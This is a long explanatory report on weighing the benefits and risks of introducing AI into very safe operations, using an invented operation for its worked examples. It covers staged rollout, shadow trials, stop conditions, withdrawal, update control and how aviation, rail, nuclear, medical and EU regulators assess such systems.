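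Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, the earlier start nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. This is because the slightly safer cars save some lives straight away, and developers can use the experience from the road to improve them sooner.

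The argument is strong for driving because the remaining harm is large. About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so cars that were 10 percent safer could eventually have saved 3,700 lives a year. The same improvement would save ten a year in the invented operation. Waiting there would lose far fewer lives, but a new failure mode could kill as many people as it would anywhere else.

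Kalra and Groves also assume that somebody knows the cars are 10 percent safer. The invented operation would have to run for about 600 years to have an 80 percent chance of showing a 10 percent improvement at 95 percent confidence. American roads had about as many fatal crashes in a week as the operation would have accidents in those 600 years, although a small fleet of new cars would need much longer than a week to collect the evidence. Developers also learn less from deployment where failures are rare, because they have few accidents to study. The warning that perfection is the wrong standard still applies. If strong evidence from elsewhere showed that an AI made flying 10 percent safer, refusing it because it still caused an occasional accident would lead to more deaths.

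### The value of waiting

Even an AI that passes a cost-benefit test may be worth delaying if the decision is hard to reverse. Suppose the operator is 95 percent sure that the AI is at the bottom of the range and 5 percent sure that it is at the top. Adding it saves an expected 6.1 lives a year. Suppose also that a year's study would reveal the true rate, and that the AI could not be removed once installed. Waiting would give up the 6.1 lives expected to be saved that year, but being able to reject a bad AI would save an expected 6.75 more lives every year after that. The gain would exceed the loss from waiting within a year of the AI's introduction.

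Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman build a similar idea into a model of the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In the model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster, and some industries that adopt it can't go back to the old one. Society becomes more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

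The model is highly simplified, and its recommendation depends on how people learn. In the invented operation, an AI at the break-even rate has an 86 percent chance of causing no accident in its first year, so a year without an accident should increase confidence only slightly. Waiting helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime, which can come from simulations, shadow operation or other operators' experience. If the missing evidence can come only from use, the operator has to use the AI to get it, preferably on a small scale and where failures do little damage. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing for new technologies when certain failures are tolerable, but not to manage harms that are irreversible or existential.

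### Questions for choosing a rule

A case may need more than one rule, so finding one suitable answer isn't a reason to stop partway through the list. The harms that are hardest to undo come first.

1. Could one failure kill far more people than any past accident, with nothing to stop the harm from growing? If so, set a limit on the worst outcomes, and refuse the AI if nobody can show that it stays within the limit.
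2. Would the AI be slow or impossible to remove? If so, wait as long as useful evidence is still arriving from elsewhere.
3. Is the main benefit money, time or capacity? If so, apply the French rule first, so that savings can't pay for extra deaths, and compare costs and benefits only among the options that pass.
4. Is the main benefit fewer deaths? If so, compare expected deaths, using a range of beliefs about the new accident rate, and use the British rule to decide which safeguards to add.
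5. Does some frequent event rise and fall with the accident rate? If so, run a non-inferiority test on it, with the operation's record before AI as the fixed baseline.
6. Are some people exposed far more often than others? If so, add a limit on individual risk like the German one.

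## Introducing the AI in steps and deciding in advance when to withdraw it

An operator who can limit an AI's use and remove it quickly can accept more uncertainty about it. In the invented operation, an AI at ten times the break-even rate adds a net 135 deaths in a year if every site uses it, but about seven if one site in twenty does. The usual procedure is to run the AI while nobody acts on its output, then let it advise on cases where a mistake would do little harm, then use it fully at a few sites before extending it to others.

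### Shadow operation

A children's hospital in Toronto used shadow operation to test a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model ran on new patients, but doctors didn't see the results. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the first tests, before shadow operation, the model had a 90 percent chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. In shadow operation the figure was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, mainly because the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the figure to 85 percent, and a retrained version reached 91 percent on a further set of patients. Nobody had needless surgery because of the bad predictions, since doctors never saw them.

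Live data can also show whether an AI is fast enough. NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, gave experimental AI agents its trainee controllers' radar exams in a simulated airspace, and the agents failed. According to CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the researchers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could respond in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning.

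Shadow operation, with the AI's output hidden from staff, reveals almost nothing about how people will respond to it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, on a British trial of chest X-ray software, notes that hiding the output eliminated the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. Hiding the output also makes this bias impossible to measure. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most trials of this kind report technical accuracy, and far fewer discuss how people would work with the tool. Because no one sees what would have happened if staff had followed a recommendation, experts have to judge which recommendations were dangerous.

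The hypothetical operation can tolerate 1.5 dangerous errors per million runs if reviewers stop 99 percent of them. In a year of shadow operation at every site, an AI exactly at that limit would make 15 dangerous errors on average. If the AI makes eight or fewer, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below the limit. An AI with a third of the permitted error rate has a 93 percent chance of passing this test. A full year also covers every season.

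### Advice where mistakes are cheap

The AI can then start advising on decisions that can't cause an accident, such as a choice between two safe routes. This shows whether staff understand the advice, how often they follow it and how much of their time it takes. Operation Blue Skies, a trial over the North Atlantic, is similarly limited. According to ATC Network's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*, AI models will identify small altitude changes that reduce the warming from aircraft condensation trails. The trial will run on about 20 to 40 days each winter, and controllers will handle the changes through their normal channels.

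Good results on easy cases don't show how staff will treat the AI's advice in an emergency. Before the AI advises on anything dangerous, its reviewers should catch about 300 planted errors in a row, which is enough to support the 99 percent figure. Everyone should also know how to switch the AI off and whose instruction to follow if the AI and a person disagree.

### From one site to twenty

Using the AI fully at one site reveals problems with workload, training and handovers that simulations are unlikely to reproduce. The operator should choose a site at random or a difficult one, because a site that volunteers probably has unusually keen staff.

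One site has only 500,000 runs a year, so even an AI at ten times the break-even rate has a 93 percent chance of causing no accident there in a year. A year without a dangerous error would rule out only rates above six per million, four times the limit. The AI should therefore keep running in shadow at the other 19 sites, where evidence about its errors accumulates much faster.

Before adding sites, the operator should check that near misses have not risen compared with sites without the AI, and that staff can still work without it. The next group might have five sites, and the one after that ten. The FAA skipped intermediate stages when it extended SMART from three airports to all 22 en route centres.

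### Ten years to notice a doubling

Once the AI is in wide use, the operator can monitor the number of accidents, but a rise can take years to detect. Suppose the AI doubles accidents from one a year to two. To have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, the operator needs about ten years of data. The signal would be 16 or more accidents in those ten years, which has a 4.9 percent chance at the old rate and an 84 percent chance at the doubled rate.

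| Accidents a year with the AI | Time to detect the rise | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 290 years | About 4,300 |
| 2 | 10 years | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4 months | About 300 |

These times assume the total is checked once, at the end of the period. Checking every year and stopping at the first alarming total would detect some increases earlier but also produce more false alarms, unless the threshold were higher.

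An operator learns much more from investigating an accident's cause than from counting accidents. Suppose the operator is 95 percent sure that the AI causes accidents at a tenth of the break-even rate, and gives a 5 percent chance to ten times the break-even rate. If the AI causes an accident in its first year of full use, the probability of the higher rate rises to 73 percent. Keeping the AI would then add an expected 95 deaths a year, so one such accident is reason enough to switch it off.

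### What to watch instead

If near misses were independent of one another and happened 1,000 times as often as accidents, the operator could detect a doubling of their rate in about four days. The operator can also monitor the AI and the people using it, but each of these indicators can mislead.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Growing danger of a familiar kind | May not predict new kinds of disaster; reporting habits change |
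| Overrides, when staff reject the AI's advice | Bad advice or lost trust | A fall may mean better advice or less checking |
| AI actions nobody can explain | Possible new failure modes | People easily invent a plausible explanation |
| Time to recover when the AI is switched off | Lost skills, missing staff or equipment | Planned tests usually happen in easy conditions |
| Planted errors that staff miss | Weaker checking | Testers plant only errors they can imagine |

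Near misses are least informative about the faults that pose the greatest tail risk. An AI could halve the number of trains that pass red signals but introduce a fault that gives no warning until it sends two trains onto the same track. The count of near misses would then fall even though the danger of a collision had grown. There was a warning the night before the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, but the crew's report was incomplete. Only one odd event may precede a new kind of disaster, so someone has to read unusual reports individually as well as count them.

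Planted errors also keep reviewers in practice, because people find targets more easily when the targets appear more often. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a control room, the software must withdraw a planted error before anyone can act on it.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a similar choice in hospitals. Hospitals can easily track a model's inputs and outputs, but this may miss changes that matter to patients. Tracking results requires knowing the right answer, which may not be readily available.

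### Stop conditions that people will use

A stop condition is a written rule that defines what result will lead the operator to pause or withdraw the AI. It is agreed before launch because afterwards the people who chose the AI have a reputation to protect and can explain away almost any single bad result.

Writing a rule doesn't mean people will follow it. Airlines tell pilots to break off a landing, or "go around", if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that only around 3 percent of those end in a go-around. At those rates, pilots should break off about 40 of every 1,000 approaches but break off only about one of those 40.

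*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) found that pilots considered the criteria for abandoning a landing unrealistic and that managers paid little attention to violations. It recommends more realistic criteria, automatic alerts, compliance targets and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. Someone introducing an AI can similarly test the stop conditions on shadow data, set up automatic alerts for when one is met, and record every time nobody acts on it.

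Stopping can be dangerous too. Flight crews reported that one in ten go-arounds (abandoned landings) had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Switching off an AI in the middle of a busy shift could cause the very accident that switching it off was meant to prevent. The stop condition should therefore specify whether staff finish current runs first and how much traffic they can accept afterwards.

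In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from an AI model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent as COVID-19 arrived. Total alerts rose 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, though the study did not measure their accuracy.

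Any operator should be able to reject the AI's advice for a run, and any shift supervisor should be able to switch it off at their site. A named safety director, who doesn't report to the head of the AI project, should be able to stop it everywhere. Restarting should require more people to agree than stopping did. Supervisors shouldn't have to prove that the AI is dangerous before pausing it, because the pause would then usually come too late.

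### Why withdrawal gets harder

Managers who have spent a lot on an AI may keep it to avoid admitting a loss. That money is a sunk cost, which they can't recover by keeping the AI, so only future costs and benefits should affect whether they withdraw it.

Dependence on an AI makes withdrawing it more dangerous. Suppose an AI raises deaths in the invented operation from 100 a year to 115. If managers withdraw it in its first month, staff can return to the old methods and save 15 lives a year. Five years later, staff may be so out of practice that deaths rise to 200 in the first year without the AI before returning to 100. Withdrawal would then cause 85 extra deaths in the first year and save 15 lives in each later year, so it would take almost seven years before it had saved more lives than it lost. Even managers who think only about safety can therefore find a harmful AI hard to remove.

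Regular work without the AI prevents much of this. If every operator works one shift in twenty without it, the operation gives up a twentieth of the AI's benefit, or 0.75 lives a year, but staff keep the skills they need during an outage, and managers learn how well people perform unaided. Simulators can cover difficult conditions that are too risky for a live drill.

The old method also needs equipment, spare parts and enough people. An operator who plans to cut staff should wait until the AI has passed its trial, and should count the cost of keeping the old method in reserve as part of the AI's price. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so operators have few examples to copy.

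People must also be able to reach the off switch when other systems are down. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found that a network-wide failure could cut its engineers off from the tools they needed to repair it. The company built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

### Updates are new changes

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million computers, although it was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 pieces of information but another supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed through testing and several earlier releases because none of them used the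 missing piece. The update was a set of detection rules, but a new version of an AI model can expose a hidden fault in the same way.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a failed update to a machine-learning system that detects automated traffic. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) reports that the outage disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare had been sending such changes to its whole network almost instantly. It now releases most of them gradually, automatically reverses those that cause trouble, and keeps using the last working version if a new one is unreadable. For one important service, it updates non-paying customers first.

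Waiting between stages helps only if someone is monitoring the system. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe how an automatic system at the company once calculated that a critical service needed far less computing capacity than it was using. The system delayed cutting the capacity for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the cut caused a major outage.

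A short trial at one site catches only faults that appear quickly. In the invented operation, one site handles about 1,370 runs a day, so a one-day trial there can reveal a fault that affects one run in 100 but will probably miss one that affects one in a million. Each new version should therefore also be tested on a year of recorded cases before release. The operator's contract should prohibit the supplier from changing the model without notice and require it to keep the previous version available.

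*AEGIS*, a system for approving updates to medical AI, sets the pass marks in advance. In its sepsis example, it rejects a version that detects fewer than 65 percent of cases in a fixed set of 4,067 patients, and requires a clinical review below 66 percent. That one-point margin is too narrow, because even if 1,000 of those patients had sepsis, the sampling error would be about 1.5 percentage points. Developers may also gradually tune a model to a fixed test set, so some of the cases should be new each time.

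### Error budgets

Online services have a stop rule that works well for frequent, minor failures. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) defines an error budget as 100 percent minus the service's reliability target. A service with a target of 99.9 percent and a million requests in four weeks may therefore fail 1,000 of them. If it exceeds that budget, the team stops all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again, and the chief technology officer settles disputes. Stopping releases is sensible because, in Thurgood's account, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages.

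The budget also settles a recurring argument between people who want to release new features and people who want stability. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that developers may spend the whole budget on launching faster. This arrangement can fail even for online services. Google Cloud (2018) warns that a major outage could use up a month's budget and freeze releases for a month, which may be unacceptable in practice.

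This scheme doesn't suit rare disasters. The invented operation has about 770,000 runs in four weeks, so at its baseline rate the budget would be 0.077 accidents, and a single accident would exceed it thirteenfold. If there were no accidents, managers would see an untouched budget as a reason to make more changes, although four weeks without an accident is almost no evidence of safety. Few people would also accept an airline allowing for passenger deaths in order to launch something faster.

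In the USENIX article, the Google engineers say that some of their products now have an error budget of zero for losses that must never occur, such as data loss. Error budgets can still help a very safe operation control its frequent problems. For example, an operator could stop adding features when the AI's false alarms or outages exceed a monthly limit.

### A one-page plan for the invented operation

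The operation has 20 sites with 100 operators each. A dangerous error is a recommendation that would probably cause an accident if someone followed it. The AI runs at all 20 sites throughout, in shadow mode wherever staff aren't yet using it.

| Step | Where and for how long | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | All sites, one year | At most eight dangerous errors in 10 million runs |
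| Low-stakes advice | One site, three months | Staff catch 300 of 300 planted errors |
| Limited use | One site for six months, then five for six months | No rise in near misses; staff recover safely when the AI is switched off |
| Wider use | Ten sites, then 18; two stay without the AI for two years | Same conditions at each increase |

- **Withdraw the AI everywhere** if an investigation finds that it caused an accident, or if it makes four dangerous errors in a quarter.
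- **Return to shadow operation** if staff miss four of the 300 planted errors in any later quarter, since they are then catching fewer than 99 percent.
- **Drills:** every operator works one shift in twenty without the AI.
- **Updates:** each new version runs on a year of recorded cases, then at one site for a week, then at five, before it reaches the rest.
- **Authority:** any supervisor can stop the AI at one site and the safety director can stop it everywhere. Restarting needs the director and an outside reviewer.

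The threshold of four comes from the break-even rate, which allows 1.5 dangerous errors per million runs when reviewers stop 99 percent of them. The 20 sites have 2.5 million runs a quarter:

> 2.5 million × 1.5 per million = 3.75 dangerous errors a quarter

An AI at a third of the limit would reach four by chance in about 4 percent of quarters, or once every six or seven years. An AI at twice the limit would reach four in 94 percent of quarters. In one quarter of full use, the second AI would cause 0.075 accidents, or about eight deaths, on average. An operator who relied on the accident count instead could take decades to discover the problem.

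## What regulators ask for

An operator with a plan like this may still need a regulator's permission, and the regulator will probably judge the plan by different criteria. Most safety rules require the risk from a new system to be acceptable, but few require the system to prevent any accidents. An AI that saves 15 lives a year may therefore have to meet the same standard as one that saves none.

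### Finished and unfinished rules

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) covers AI on aircraft and is a plan, not a regulation. The agency expects its existing rules to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning models that stay fixed once in service. Those rules require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The industry lacks an agreed way to show this for AI, so the FAA and each applicant agree on the evidence required in a project-specific document called an issue paper.

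The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general specifications for "AI trustworthiness" in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies, are jointly writing the technical standard that would support both approaches, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication was planned for June 2026. In the autumn, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

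The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers all industries, sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties apply directly to AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. For aircraft and trains, the Act works through each industry's own rules, so EASA is writing some for aviation. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as electricity supply and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a buyer should check which dates now apply.

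Other industries mostly rely on general safety rules. A 2013 EU regulation, the common safety method, governs changes to railways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an AI strategy in 2023 and a study of gaps in its guidance in 2024, but nuclear plants still change their equipment under older rules. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published voluntary principles for using AI in power grids and other industrial control systems. US medical-device law is further along, because Congress changed it in 2022 to let regulators approve future changes to a device in advance.

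| Rules | Must the applicant show a benefit? | Compared with | New model version | Tools that only advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, AI on aircraft | No | Fixed limits for each kind of failure | New safety assurance | Covered, often at a lower level |
| EASA's approach | No | The confidence expected of ordinary software | Reassessed where the change matters | Covered |
| EU railway changes | No | Accepted practice, a similar system or calculated risk | Treated as another change | Covered if they affect safety |
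| US nuclear plants | No | The plant as already analysed | Treated as another change | Often outside |
| US medical devices | Yes, or equivalence to an older device | Risk to the patient, or the older device | Allowed within an approved plan | Some exempt |
| EU AI Act | No | "Acceptable" risk, with no number | Reassessed if substantial and unplanned | Some exempt |
| CISA principles | Advised, as a business case | Other ways to do the job | Continued testing advised | Covered, but voluntary |

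### The applicant proves, and often decides what needs proof

All the binding rules put the burden of proof on whoever supplies or introduces the AI. The FAA is unusually firm about this, and wants people to treat AI as a tool and stop describing it as a copilot, because software, unlike a copilot, can't be responsible for a mistake. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the designer.

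Applicants are often the first to judge how much scrutiny they will get. Under the railway method, the company proposing a change decides whether it is significant enough for the full process, which includes an independent assessor. The company must consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. It must also add up earlier changes that were not significant on their own. An AI that took over a safety check would be hard to call insignificant on those criteria. Nuclear operators also screen their own changes, and under the AI Act a supplier can conclude that its tool is exempt if it documents its reasons and registers the tool.

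Self-screening saves regulators from reviewing every software purchase. It also gives a company that wants to avoid delay a reason to call a change small, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as an extension of an existing function.

### Fixed limits depend on the hazard rating

Aviation rules limit how often each kind of failure may happen, based on how bad its effects would be. Suppose a run in the invented operation lasts two hours, for a total of 20 million hours a year. A failure that could destroy the aircraft may happen at most about once in a billion hours, which works out to 0.02 accidents, or two deaths, a year. That is well below the break-even rate of 0.15 accidents. But the limit applies to each kind of failure separately. An AI with eight such kinds of failure, all at the limit, would cause 0.16 accidents a year and do slightly more harm than good.

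At the limit for "major" failures, one in 100,000 hours, the hypothetical operation could have 200 of them a year. If one in 1,300 of these caused an accident despite that rating, the AI's whole benefit would be gone. The fixed limit therefore protects a very safe operation only if the engineers rated the hazard correctly. Engineers can get this badly wrong, as Boeing did when it rated the MCAS hazard in normal flight as "major".

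The new standard, ED-324, uses the same ratings. Engineers assign software a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. The first edition goes no higher than level C, where failure would be major. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will also start by refusing AI at levels A and B. This keeps AI out of the functions where failure is most dangerous while experience is limited, but it doesn't keep AI out of a function that somebody has wrongly rated as C.

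Under the railway method, the applicant can follow accepted codes of practice, compare the change with a similar system that has a good record, or calculate the risk. For technical failures that could directly kill many people, the target is again one failure in a billion hours. There will seldom be a similar system to compare with a new kind of AI, so its supplier would usually have to calculate the risk, which requires evidence that is hard to get from testing.

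### The nuclear rule on new kinds of accident

One US nuclear rule comes close to asking about new failure modes directly. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, as it has long stood, lets an operator change a plant without prior approval only if the change passes several tests. It must not raise the frequency of an accident already analysed by more than a minimal amount, and it must not create the possibility of a different type of accident. (A 2025 executive order told the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, so an operator should check the current wording.)

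Under this test, an AI that reduces every known type of accident still needs approval if it introduces a single new type. The test is a sensible way to decide which systems to review, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to approve them, since a new type of accident may be rare enough to be worth accepting.

For that decision, NRC guidance on risk-informed changes compares the plant's calculated risk before and after. It treats an increase in the chance of core damage as very small if it is less than one in a million per reactor-year. At a plant with two reactors, an increase at that limit would mean an average of one extra core-damage event every 500,000 years. If each event cost as much as Fukushima, the expected loss would be $332,000 a year, or 44 percent of the $750,000 that a document-search tool like Diablo Canyon's might save.

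### Medicine asks about benefit, with an easier route

Manufacturers of the highest-risk medical devices in the United States must show that the probable benefit to patients outweighs the probable risk. No other binding rule in the table requires this so directly. But most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the older device did little good, as may have been true of the early mammogram software, the new one may do little good too.

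Regulators elsewhere have a reason not to ask about benefits. An airline that buys a useless but harmless device wastes only its own money, so the FAA has no need to stop it. This reasoning works if the device is harmless. In a very safe operation, nobody can show that a new AI adds no risk at all, so it has to offer some benefit to the people who bear the possible risk. A small possible risk is easier to justify for a tool that prevents crashes than for one that saves typing.

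CISA and its partners come closer to this view than most. They advise operators to examine the business case for an AI before connecting it to equipment, including whether an established technology would work instead. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Their principles are voluntary, so operators can skip the comparison with established technology.

Some binding grid rules help with AI even though they don't mention it. After the alarm failure in the 2003 blackout, North American reliability standards came to require a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm system stops working, which is just as useful if that system is a neural network.

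### When the model changes

The FAA distinguishes learned AI from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates. A company may collect data while a system is in service and use it to train a better version, but every new version has to go through safety assurance. The agency recognises that this limits how often a company can update its system. It gives low priority to methods for approving learning AI, and the first edition of ED-324 excludes such systems.

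Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that in Europe, the applicant must also analyse the effect of any change to the hardware or software platform that runs a model and determine which parts of the assessment to repeat. This applies even when a supplier moves an unchanged model to a cheaper chip, because small differences between the training computer and the one on the aircraft can alter the model's behaviour.

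US medical-device law lets manufacturers update devices faster by getting changes approved in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the effect on benefits and risks. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a scan-reading model for a new type of scanner, as long as the model still meets the agreed accuracy. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the supplier planned and documented for the first assessment don't require another one.

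These plans suit narrow changes with clear tests, but they are poorly suited to a tool built on a general-purpose language model, because the supplier may replace the whole model every few months for reasons unrelated to the operator's work. Nobody can describe such a change in advance in enough detail to get it approved. An operator in a very safe industry would have to keep the same version of the model or repeat most of the assessment each time the supplier replaces it.

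The manufacturer's impact assessment compares the changed device with the unchanged one, which helps keep a series of small declines from going unnoticed. Aviation and rail regulators could adopt this comparison even if they never allow updates without review.

### What "advisory" changes

Calling a tool advisory has different effects in different industries. Collins Aerospace has developed an AI that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial partly because it could do little harm. Since a pilot reviews every recommendation, the tool was assigned a lower software level, level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the neural network still had to meet the same safety standard as conventional software.

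EASA's proposal also covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. At a conference in September 2026, the agency displayed a cockpit system that organises information, compares options and identifies uncertainty during a decision. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still decides. Ryan reports that EASA has extended its guidance to more automated systems, including some where the human user may not be present.

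US law can exempt software from medical device regulation if it gives a health professional a recommendation and lets them review the reasons for themselves, so that they don't mainly rely on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as an AI that reads mammograms. Under the EU AI Act, some uses on the high-risk list don't count as high-risk if the AI only prepares material for a human assessment or performs a narrow procedural task.

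Both exemptions assume that a person will review the output, but the legal test is only whether someone can. The harm depends on whether the review actually happens, and a doctor with two minutes per patient may never open the explanation.

SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool, falls outside the agency's AI roadmap, which excludes using AI to make airspace more efficient. The agency's general safety procedures still apply to it, as do rules such as the Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which covers the department's internal uses of AI. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports a push for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the tool's risks. An outside review makes particular sense here because the FAA both uses the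 tool and regulates aviation safety.

If a regulator asks for less evidence because people will catch the AI's mistakes, it should ask the applicant to measure how many they catch. If people catch 85 percent instead of 99 percent, fifteen times as many mistakes get through. The first edition of ED-324 leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE is preparing to cover in a separate report. Until regulators connect the report to the standard, an applicant could meet the software standard without testing whether people catch the tool's mistakes, even though the tool was judged low-risk on the assumption that they do.

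### The case for asking more

The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards and that new regulations, standards and tests are needed. Their main reason is that these components learn from statistics that discount rare events, which cause nearly all the harm in a very safe operation. They compare a leading image classifier's 3 percent error rate with the one-in-a-billion rate that safety-critical systems commonly require. The comparison is rough because a misread picture seldom causes an accident by itself. The Academies propose surrounding the AI with other sensors and safeguards rather than waiting for a perfect classifier.

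Limits on the conditions in which an AI may operate raise a harder problem. A regulator might approve a system only for daylight and clear weather, and require it to switch itself off otherwise. But the system may need another AI to recognise fog, and that AI also makes mistakes, so the limit is only as reliable as the software that detects the conditions.

Regulators accept that the usual evidence is missing for AI. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement and list the ways each part could fail. The FAA says neither method applies to a large neural network, whose abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It has also criticised the draft ED-324 for focusing on how developers build a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input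 changes slightly. The FAA has a good point, because Rushby's doubts about judging ordinary software by its development process apply to AI too.

### The case for asking less

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that an AI should face no higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. The association, which represents US manufacturers, wants new rules only where regulators find a real gap in the existing ones, and wants regulators to start with low-risk uses. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the principle is reasonable, because passengers have no reason to prefer a system without a neural network if both kinds cause the same number of accidents.

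It is hard to establish that the risk is the same. A maker of conventional software can offer traceable code and decades of experience with similar products, while a maker of AI usually can't. Holding both to the same accident rate may therefore mean asking the AI's maker for more evidence, and for different kinds. The association and the National Academies disagree less about how safe an AI should be than about who should bear the burden when nobody can tell whether it is that safe.

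Delay can also do harm. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. If a good AI would save 15 lives a year in the invented operation, waiting that long would mean 45 to 75 more deaths. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, add that conflicting American and European requirements could force companies to certify each product twice. They warn that this might make some safety tools too expensive to build. They don't estimate the cost, so it is hard to say how many tools would be affected.

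Some of the expense comes from uncertainty rather than strict requirements. When a company negotiates the evidence with the regulator for each project, it can't know at the outset what it will have to provide. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers and turning recurring subjects into stable policy. That could reduce costs without increasing risk.

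The argument for lower requirements is strongest outside airline flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues write about helicopters, where AI could help crews spot obstacles or find casualties in bad conditions. Search-and-rescue flying is much more dangerous than scheduled flight, so there are more accidents to prevent and delaying a useful tool could do more harm. Under the FAA's "safety continuum", experimental aircraft and small drones already face lower requirements than airliners. A tool could therefore build a safety record in riskier flying before an airline uses it, although that record would be weaker evidence in different conditions.

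### Does any regulator compare total harm?

None of these regimes requires an applicant to compare the total deaths expected with the AI to the total expected without it. EASA expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety, but that is a forecast about the rules as a whole, not a requirement for each applicant to show that its own tool maintains that level.

The NRC's before-and-after calculation comes closest to comparing an AI's benefit with its risk. It can include both the accidents the AI prevents and those it causes, and it starts from the risk of the actual plant. But it covers only what is in the plant's risk model. If operators slowly lose the ability to work without the AI, the calculated risk stays the same until someone changes the model's assumptions about operator performance. The medical comparison has a similar gap, because it weighs benefit and risk for patients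 who receive the device and can miss the effects on patients whom the same doctors later examine without it.

An approval therefore usually means that the supplier has shown each known failure to be rare enough for its rated severity. It doesn't show that the AI will save lives. Regulators could get much of the missing evidence by asking for three more numbers: the share of past accidents that the AI would have prevented, the share of its errors that staff catch in realistic tests, and how well staff perform when the AI is switched off. The supplier can estimate only the first on its own, because the other two depend on the operator's staff.
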